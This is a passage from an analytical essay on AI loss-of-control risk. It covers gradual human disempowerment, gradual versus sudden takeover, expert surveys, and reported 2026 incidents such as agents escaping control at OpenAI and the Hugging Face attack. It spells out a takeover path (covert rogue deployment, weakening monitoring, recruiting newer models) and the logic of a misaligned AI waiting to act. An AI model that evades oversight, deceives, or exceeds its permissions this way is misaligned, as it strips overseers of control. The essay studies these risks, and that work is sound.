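This last premise seems the least secure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between institutions are neutral towards human values. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. But people can also use these links to correct problems. Voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that restricts AI, which would slow the process. The argument holds only if the incentive to replace people weakens all three systems before people can use one of them to repair the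 others. That is possible, but the evidence for it so far consists of historical parallels and plausible incentives.

### What the argument adds to Christiano's

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might end up discouraging people from reporting crimes. Christiano also warns that training can produce "greedy" patterns, which try to expand their own influence and may eventually dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

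Both of Christiano's mechanisms depend on AI systems that pursue the wrong thing, but the later argument about gradual disempowerment does not. Suppose every bank has an AI system that approves exactly the loans its directors would have approved. No system has a bad target or seeks influence, but the banks no longer need loan officers, who lose their income and their chance to refuse an unfair order. Better alignment of individual AI systems would therefore do much more to prevent the failures Christiano describes than to prevent gradual disempowerment.

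Both accounts assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out. If AI stalled while people were still better at much valuable work, employers and governments would still need them. Progress in 2026 has been fast enough to make an early stall look less likely, though it has been fastest on work that computers can check.

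### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces $1 trillion a year, and people decide how to spend $900 billion of it. Twenty years later it produces $10 trillion, of which people direct $1.8 trillion and AI systems direct the rest. People direct twice as much money as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%. This is relative disempowerment, and most people might still be satisfied with how the twenty years went.

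Now suppose that people originally spent half their money, $450 billion, on food, housing and energy, and that competition from AI systems for land and electricity raises those prices fivefold. Entertainment might be almost free, but the same necessities would cost $2.25 trillion, more than all the money people have. Their disempowerment is now absolute, although their income has doubled and the economy is ten times as large.

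Kulveit and colleagues compare a relative loss of human influence over culture to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states.

A classification by the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) helps to show what people lose at each stage. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI systems could disempower people in three ways:

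- **Domination:** AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** AI systems undermine people's power to get the things they want.
- **Disenfranchisement:** AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

People who direct 18% of spending are well on the way to disenfranchisement, but they aren't incapacitated until they can't afford food. Neither stage requires domination, such as automated police enforcing rules that no person had approved. Gradual disempowerment is therefore mainly disenfranchisement, and it is a passive loss of control at the level of society.

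Influence could also pass to a few people instead of to AI systems. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but extreme case in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. If a few hundred owners were in charge, humanity would still have control in one sense, but nearly everyone would have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that power could pass to AI systems and leave even the owners with little.

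### What to measure

Three numbers would bear fairly directly on the argument. None of them is conclusive, because each could change for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Indicator | Value | Other reasons it could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | About 60% in the United States, and stable for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues | Weaker unions, higher rents, or a new way of counting self-employed people's income |
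| Share of state revenue that comes from workers | No exact figure, but taxes on individual incomes and payrolls have recently supplied over four-fifths of US federal revenue | Tariffs, cuts in income tax, or an ageing population |
| Share of AI-made decisions that a person could reverse | No reliable figure | Longer contracts, more complex laws, or staff cuts |

The figure for labour's share is a baseline from before AI agents did much paid work, so it is little evidence of their effect. A stable share would also be weak reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before AI can do every task. Wages rise at first because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable, and they collapse when too many people compete for too little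 of it. In this model, wage data would give little warning until shortly before the collapse.

Labour's share could also stay high while human influence declined. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A lawyer who signs whatever contract her AI assistant drafts would still earn a salary and be counted as employed, even though she no longer exercised her own judgement over the contract.

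The revenue figure overstates how much the government depends on work, because individual income tax includes tax on dividends and other investment income. A better measure would count only taxes on wages. The government could then estimate how much revenue it would lose if a tenth of the country's workers stopped working for a year, which is closer to the leverage citizens have.

The third indicator comes nearest to measuring control, but somebody would have to collect the data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. That would show how much people delegate, but not whether they could resume making those decisions themselves. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents seemed irreversible, but that doesn't answer the question either, because a policy can become hard to reverse even when each small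 action behind it is easy to undo.

A ministry could instead choose 100 AI-made decisions at random each year and ask officials to reverse them within a month, without help from the system that made them. If they reversed 80, the true share they could reverse would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. A fall to 50 the next year would be a clear warning. But the officials might have become less skilled for another reason, such as a hiring freeze, so the ministry would need to run the same exercise on decisions made by people.

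*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a single score for human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. It acknowledges that the score depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and doesn't show how influence is distributed. A country ruled by a thousand people and a country where everyone has a modest say could both score 0.5. Separate indicators are harder to misread, although they don't give a single summary figure.

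The baseline for measuring this loss is also uncertain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing and how anyone would measure that. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions now serve people to some extent and could come to serve them less. But without measurements from before AI became widespread, it would be hard to tell whether a decline had already begun by then.

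### People would keep their property and their votes

People who own shares in AI companies would receive part of what AI earns, even if nobody would pay for their work. Kulveit and colleagues reply with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs who controlled the new sources of wealth.

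The example supports only part of the reply. Many aristocrats lost influence but stayed rich, which is relative disempowerment. A landowner who had bought shares in railways and mills would have lost less. As long as courts enforce property rights, ownership could therefore protect people who hold a broad range of assets. It would do little for households that depend mainly on wages, unless a government redistributed shares or income.

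Redistribution depends on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but argue that politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They also argue that elections get much of their force from the state's need for its citizens, and that this need would shrink.

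Their main evidence is the history of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong, since both are high-income countries. The two countries fit relative disempowerment much better, because their rulers provide for citizens who have little say in government.

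Norway is a counterexample, with great oil wealth and a strong democracy, although it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes wages heavily. Pensioners are another. They do little paid work, but governments in many democracies treat them with great care because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. It is less clear that they would if the state needed hardly anyone's labour, because pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who have their own reasons to keep elections fair.

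Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over from people as the driving force in society. He said in a lecture at Harvard that someone who held that view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do now, would have expected far more joblessness and disempowerment than has happened, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball conceded that he could be wrong, for instance if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

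This is a fair point against anyone who predicted quick effects. It is weaker against the argument that people lose their leverage only when AI can replace nearly all of their work, and that wages may rise first. Anyone who accepts that reply should say what would count as evidence against gradual disempowerment. One example would be an industry in which AI did almost all the work for ten years while its former workers kept their incomes and influence over how it ran.

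### Aligned AI would warn its users

If everyone had a loyal AI assistant, people might learn that they were losing influence long before they noticed it themselves. The assistant could explain what a new law would do, or point out that an employer was about to become dependent on one supplier. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that represent people's interests among the possible remedies.

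A warning doesn't remove the competitive incentive to hand control to AI. Suppose honest AI advisers tell ten shipping companies that letting AI run the whole business will leave people with less influence over trade. Each company also learns that it will go bankrupt if it keeps human managers while the other nine do not. All ten may then replace their human managers with AI, even though they had accurate advice and would have preferred a different result.

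Good advice could help the ten companies reach an agreement, or persuade a government to set one rule for all of them. The objection is therefore stronger where people can make binding agreements, and competition between states is the harder case. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it.

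The objection also assumes that people could understand the warning and act on it. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A user who can't follow an assistant's explanation has to take its warning on trust, which makes the warning an instruction in practice.

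### Delegating a task and delegating government

People often delegate tasks without giving up authority. A patient, for example, lets a surgeon operate but decides whether to have the operation. In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about this distinction.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Executives at other companies had been objecting to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

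Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had used the same phrase that month about a gradual handover of society's future, Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

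The distinction depends on whether people can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping these powers. The table applies this test to four things Amodei has discussed.

| What AI would do | Who would set the goal? | Could people take it back? | Task or government? |
|---|---|---|---|
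| Drive a car | The passenger, within traffic law | Yes, while enough people can still drive | Task |
| Design a cancer drug | A company, subject to a regulator | Yes, by refusing approval | Task |
| Build the next AI models | An AI company | Only while its researchers understand the work | Task, but one that could weaken control of many others |
| Distribute income | AI systems, perhaps using values derived from people's | Only if people could overrule them | Government |

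In his reply, Amodei recognised the difficulty in the third row. He said that AI's role in building its successors might need limits. Castro reports that Amodei was concerned that capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can control or adapt to them.

The last row comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who receives what is a large part of what parliaments do. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares these AI systems to parents who provide for their children and decide how to reward or punish them. Amodei offered the idea with deep uncertainty, as one possibility among others, so it doesn't show that he wants AI to govern. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will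 to AI* (2026) reports that his reply in November did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders more explicit.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation has some merit, since OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher while calling for people to stay in charge. Forecasters can learn more about delegation from the three companies' products than from their leaders' statements.

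Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who says that rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if nobody accepted rule by AI. A ministry might let AI forecast the effects of its policies, then draft its bills, then answer legislators' questions about them. At each step the ministry would delegate a task, and the minister would still sign every bill. But after ten years, the ministry might have nobody who could write or check a bill without the AI system, so the minister would have the authority to reject its advice but no practical alternative.

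A yearly reliance drill, in which a ministry's staff had to draft one bill and estimate its cost without AI, could detect a gradual loss of human influence over the state. Asking Amodei, Altman and Wang whether they favour government by AI would not detect it, because all three could sincerely say no while it happened.

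## Whether the transition would be gradual or sudden

People could lose control to AI gradually, with no identifiable date, as when a ministry's staff slowly forget how to write bills themselves. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a day when AI systems act and people find that they can't stop them. Whether the transition would be gradual involves three separate questions, which can have different answers: whether AI's capabilities grow smoothly, whether people's control declines smoothly, and whether people would notice in time.

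### Capability, control and notice

Smooth growth in capability can cause an abrupt change in what an AI agent can do. Suppose breaking out of a company's network takes 20 steps, and a failure at any step alerts the security team. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will get out in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), one that succeeds 95% of the time will get out in 36%, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will get out in 82%. Someone who tested only single steps would see a modest improvement from 90% to 99%, while the chance of escape rose almost sevenfold.

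The Hugging Face attack is a real case in which the three answers differ. Barry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the research group Epoch AI had expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on cybersecurity benchmarks and expert assessments. Capability was therefore roughly what forecasters expected, but OpenAI lost control of the agents quickly and was slow to notice.

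The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a line from a character in Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, who says he went bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly". Tkeshelashvili adds that the most dangerous case is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. A gradual loss is therefore not necessarily safe, because although people have more time to notice it, each day's change is smaller.

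### The case for a gradual transition

Control comes in degrees, and people can lose it over one AI system while keeping it over a company or a country. They also hand it over in stages. A bank might let an agent read accounts in the spring, draft payments in the autumn, and send payments under £500 the year after. Its staff can see how the agent behaves at each stage before they give it more permissions. If the agent is misaligned, it will probably first act harmfully while its permissions are still limited, so the harm will probably be small.

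Organisations also change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from people's decisions to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that nobody can adapt. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They call this their median outcome and give it no probability.

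Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of the transition will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want to measure how close it is. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

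The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, ministries and other organisations that have good reasons to be slow, but much weaker for AI companies. An AI company can invent a method, build it into an agent and use the agent internally without waiting for a regulator or a customer. At OpenAI, agents' total running time rose in a single summer from less than the research staff's working time to about three times that amount. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit how much damage a misaligned system could do to the rest of society, but it would not stop a company from losing control of its own operations.

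Granting permissions one at a time also protects people less over time. The bank will judge each new permission against the last one, and a year without accidents will look like a reason to go further. Meanwhile, the clerks who used to send payments will find other jobs, so withdrawing the tenth permission might close the bank for a month, when withdrawing the first would have taken an afternoon.

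### The case for a sudden transition

A misaligned AI system that could plan ahead would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could stop it, because they would retrain it or switch it off if it resisted. If it waited until they could no longer stop it, they would see no clear sign of its aims before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, are the best-known advocates of taking this possibility seriously.

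Whether waiting makes sense for an AI system depends on how long it can expect to last. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts today and an 80% chance if it acts in two years. If it has a 50% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 40% chance overall, so waiting is better. But AI companies replace their models often. If the system has only a 5% chance of still running in two years, waiting gives it a 4% chance, and it does slightly better by acting now. The argument for waiting therefore applies only to a system that expects to survive or expects its successors to share its aims.

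The AI failures of 2026 are fair evidence that the agents involved were not waiting for the right moment to act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a blog post marking a year since the book, lists failures that escalated from May, when agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, to the attacks on other companies in July. A system that was waiting would have done none of this where people could find it. They are weak evidence about later models, because a system that was waiting would look much like an aligned one until it acted.

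The transition could also be sudden without any deception, if AI does the research that improves AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. Its main example is the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A fast-improving program quickly crosses the gap between a weak professional and a champion, even though that gap seems large to people.

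Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner. Research has no equally clear measure of success, and agents still do much better on work that a computer can check. But Go shows why a smooth trend might not feel smooth to the people AI surpasses.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would take about 23 months (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75), instead of 60 at a constant pace. A regulator who inspected the company every three months would visit four times while the first generation was being developed, but might miss the development of the fifth, which would take about three weeks.

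Now suppose four of the original 12 months went on work that AI could not speed up, such as building data centres or waiting for long experiments. The five generations would then take 35.5 months (12 + 8 + 6 + 5 + 4.5), and the regulator would see every one of them. Much of the disagreement between Kapoor and colleagues and those who expect a sudden change is about the size of that fixed part, which nobody has measured well.

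In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a story with two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race. They named 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Kaveh (2026), who criticizes the scenario in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, says that in the race ending a superintelligence kills humanity in 2030, when people get in the way of its factories and solar panels. The killing is sudden, but it depends on a long industrial build-up. Kaveh objects that nobody can move so much material around the world quickly, or prepare a coordinated global attack undetected.

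That is a reasonable objection to the date. It would cast doubt on the loss of control itself only if people who saw the factories being built could still stop them. Otherwise, slow construction would only lengthen the time between losing control and being harmed by it.

### Vulnerability followed by a catalyst

Stix and colleagues combine a slow process with a sudden one. In their account, society gradually enters a state of vulnerability, which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. A capable AI system then already has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further human help, and only a catalyst is needed to trigger it.

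This state can arise without looking like an emergency. People can create it by installing AI in power grids and armed forces because their rivals are doing so, and by loosening its permissions because a tightly restricted system is less useful. An AI system can also create it by finding a security flaw and taking resources that nobody meant it to have.

The catalyst would be a malfunction, which for Stix and colleagues includes both misalignment and "pure malfunction", a failure in a system that has no misaligned goals. For example, when users asked some early GPT models what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the models explained the word "distribute", because the string was so rare that they had never learned to use it. This was harmless in a chatbot, but nobody would have thought to test for it, and a system in charge of an electricity grid could have an equally strange gap in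 what it has learned.

Once a society is vulnerable, loss of control may follow immediately, or it may remain "suspended", for instance because an AI system is still gathering resources or because safeguards are holding it back. Stix and colleagues point out that people might not know they were in this state or why nothing had happened yet. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because any change to a model, its permissions or its surroundings could end the suspension.

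They conclude that most of the possible pathways from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. But counting pathways doesn't give a probability, and "eventually" can mean next year or next century. Even if people remained vulnerable forever, the probability would depend on how the yearly risk changed. If each year carried a 2% chance of a malfunction that safeguards failed to contain, loss of control would become more likely than not after about 35 years (1 − 0.98³⁵ = 51%). If the chance started at 2% but better safeguards halved it every year, the total chance over all future years would be only about 4%.

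The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than people extend AI's reach. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to make that difficult, and they are probably right. They recommend holding off loss of control indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

### Cotra's path through an AI company

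Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has described a path that begins with a sudden step inside one company and continues almost invisibly. On 28 August, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI models known six months earlier, the attack seemed to be "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. Cotra soon expanded the passage to add "routing through first taking over the AI company itself". The longer version, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes, describes roughly these steps:

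1. Agents set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring and security.
3. The company hands over more of its work, until the group controls its operations and the development of future models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which makes it possible for the group to seize "hard power".

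Cotra thought that frontier agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers only the agents' ability to take the first step, not whether they will take it by then or will have taken over. Cotra called the later steps plausible but gave no date for them.

METR had found in the spring that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive an active investigation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode, Cotra said that a more durable rogue deployment might already be possible, and that if not, it was quite likely within six months unless companies dramatically improved their security.

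The same interview describes how a small deployment might grow. It could begin with 100 to 10,000 agents, few enough to escape notice among a company's ordinary computing jobs. AI companies train new models every few weeks, so a system that waits to act risks being replaced. The group could outlast any one model by sending each new model instructions for joining, or by tampering with its training data. Investigators might see contradictions in the records, but AI agents make so many careless mistakes that one more would hardly seem suspicious. People could not rely on an agent to alert them either. According to Platformer, METR searched the July records and found between three and six cases in which agents briefly considered alerting people to misconduct, but none of them did.

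The path also does not depend on very rapid progress. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but doubts that taking twice as long would expose a group of AIs willing to wait.

#### What "more than 50%" can support

The figure is a judgement of distance, not a probability. Cotra based it on the number of agents, their cooperation, their deceptiveness, and how ambitious and long-lasting their misaligned goals were. These are real differences from an agent that edits a test to make its own work pass, but nobody has a scale for measuring them. The remaining distance may also be much harder to cover than the distance covered so far.

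The chance of completing the path depends on how likely each remaining step is. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing the whole path would be 24%. At 30% per step, it would be under 1%. Someone could accept either estimate and still agree with Cotra about the distance.

The inference also depends on another jump of similar size occurring. Part of the July jump came from unusual conditions, including impossible tasks, a research model trained to be persistent, and a test that nobody was monitoring properly. OpenAI has changed some of these conditions. But the public knew of only some of the earlier incidents, so the starting point may have been worse than it looked. The trend would then be steadier than Cotra supposed, but hardly more reassuring. Häggström reports in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) that in November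 Cotra called METR's findings about faster research at Anthropic a much bigger update on AI risk than the attack.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) disputes the fourth step. Steckler was a company commander responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its weapons are offline and need people to operate them, and replacing them takes a long time; its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

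Steckler thinks AI would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight, and that each of these requires a string of unlikely events. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover of an AI company would quickly lead to a military one. But it is less decisive than it sounds, because each possible route adds to the total risk. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14%.

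The third step would be a serious loss of control even without the fourth. A group of agents that ran an AI company might not need weapons for years, as long as people kept paying for its chips and electricity. It would mainly need the company to stop checking the agents' work, which the company already has a reason to do. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company that checks everything its AI systems do will slow itself down, while one that relies on them without checking gives them the power to take over.

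### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people could not regain control of AI even if they tried. It need not coincide with any particular event.

Suppose people's capacity to retake control starts at 100 and falls by 5% a year as staff leave and backups decay. This capacity includes things such as skilled staff, backup systems, legal powers and off switches that work. The capacity people would need starts at 40 and grows by 20% a year, because AI systems become more capable and widespread and people depend on them for more. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity.

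After t years, people have 100 × 0.95^t and need 40 × 1.20^t. The two are equal when:

(1.20 / 0.95)^t = 100 / 40

t = log 2.5 / log 1.263 ≈ 3.9 years

| Years from the start | Capacity people have | Capacity they need | Could they retake control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| 1 | 95 | 48 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 | 58 | Yes |
| 3 | 86 | 69 | Yes |
| 4 | 81 | 83 | No |
| 5 | 77 | 100 | No |

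On the day the lines cross, people's capacity falls by about 0.01 and the capacity they need rises by about 0.04. The changes are nearly the same the day before and the day after. No system disobeys, no alarm goes off, and people still have four-fifths of the capacity they started with. If AI systems remain helpful, people may not find out for years that they have lost the ability to overrule them.

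If people would need a year to agree on a plan and carry it out, they would have to start even earlier, after about 2.9 years. At that point they would still have 26% more capacity than they needed, which might look like a comfortable margin.

Slowing the growth in the capacity people need delays the crossing more than preserving the capacity they have. If their capacity did not decline, the lines would cross after 5.0 years instead of 3.9. If it still fell by 5% a year but the capacity they needed grew by only 10% a year, the lines would cross after 6.3 years. To keep the lines from ever crossing, people would have to increase their capacity as fast as the need for it grew.

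The model can also include a sudden jump. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives after two years and immediately raises the capacity people need by half, from 58 to 86. People would still have 90, so they would not lose control right away. But the capacity they need would exceed the capacity they have about ten weeks later, instead of almost two years later. Historians might reasonably blame the loss of control on either the new generation or the two years of decline before it.

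The exact date is unreliable even if the model is right. If the capacity people need starts at 50 instead of 40, they have 3.0 years, and if it starts at 30, they have 5.2. A single score also does not distinguish between losing control of one company and losing influence over society, each of which would have its own line and date. Nobody could confirm the date at the time, because people might invent a new method of regaining control in year five, and then year four would not have been a point of no return.

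The absence of a visible disaster is difficult to interpret. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. Patel doubted that this had happened "because we'd see the fires from space by now". The lack of visible damage is good evidence against a deployment by agents that would have used it immediately, but poor evidence against one by agents that were waiting, or that had no use for it until their next impossible task.

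### Observations that would favour each view

No single observation would settle the dispute, but some would be hard for one view or another to explain.

| Observation | View it would favour | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures become more serious in small steps, and people contain each one before the next | Gradual, and people notice | Companies find only the clumsy failures |
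| Unannounced drills to run services without AI take longer every year, though no incident occurs | Gradual, and people may not notice | Staff cuts or worse training |
| Investigators find a rogue deployment that had hidden for months and done no harm | Sudden, after a period of waiting | A forgotten test that nobody shut down |
| Each generation of models takes much less time than the last, even in open-ended research | Sudden, because AI speeds up AI research | More computing power or more staff |
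| Agents still fail at open-ended research after several more generations | Gradual, with people setting the pace | Poorly designed tests |
| An ordinary software fault in a widely used AI system shuts down essential services for weeks | Vulnerability followed by a catalyst | A weakness that existed before AI |

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a measure that would help with the question of dependence. It defines AI research as fully automated if technical progress would slow by less than 25% after the leading company fired all its technical staff. In every major industry so far, removing all the people would have stopped production completely. No company will fire its researchers as a test, but it could send one department on holiday for a month and measure how much the work slowed. A small effect would mean that human organisation no longer limited the pace in that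 department, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect a gradual transition.

Cotra's forecast will be hard to score at the end of February 2027, because a company that reports no rogue deployments may have failed to find one. An unannounced drill with a harmless hidden deployment would help show whether such a report is reliable.

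## Surveys and forecasts of losing control

Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of a lasting rogue deployment within six months, but that is one person's judgement. Much larger groups have also given probabilities, but most were asked about extinction, damage or how capable AI will become. Few surveys have asked directly about control, and hardly any of the answers can be checked.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

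AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey to include a question on control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part in October 2023, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each received one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause and deadline they gave.

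| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | About 660 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | About 660 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

The median probability of extinction from inability to control AI is twice the median for AI advances in general. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI to make a weapon, for example. Different people answered each version, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. Psychologists have long known that people often rate a specific scenario as more likely than the broader category it belongs to, and naming a cause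 may have had that effect here.

The doubling of the median also exaggerates the difference, because people answer in round numbers. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% or less and the rest say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The means of the actual survey answers differ by only about a fifth.

Wording had a much larger effect on two other questions in the survey that sound nearly the same. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116.

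The control question asks about a permanent loss of control by humanity as a whole, so a researcher who expected agents to escape from their developers every month, without lasting harm, could reasonably have answered 0%. Nobody could score a "yes" outcome, because extinction would leave no one to do it and survivors could not confirm that their disempowerment was permanent. Without a deadline, the question can never resolve as "no" either, though the 100-year version could in 2123.

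With a 15% response rate, frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could not check whether people who never answered held different opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. That complaint is about how much attention the question gets, and does not show that the estimates are too high.

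Answers can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, more than two years had passed since the researchers were surveyed, and the new version offered ranges to pick from and described AI as "unimpeded". It is impossible to tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

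AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Even the latest answers came well before the Hugging Face attack.

### Newer surveys ask about harm

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varied greatly. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report also noted that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. This may explain part of the disagreement, since even experts who give the same probability may have quite different events in mind.

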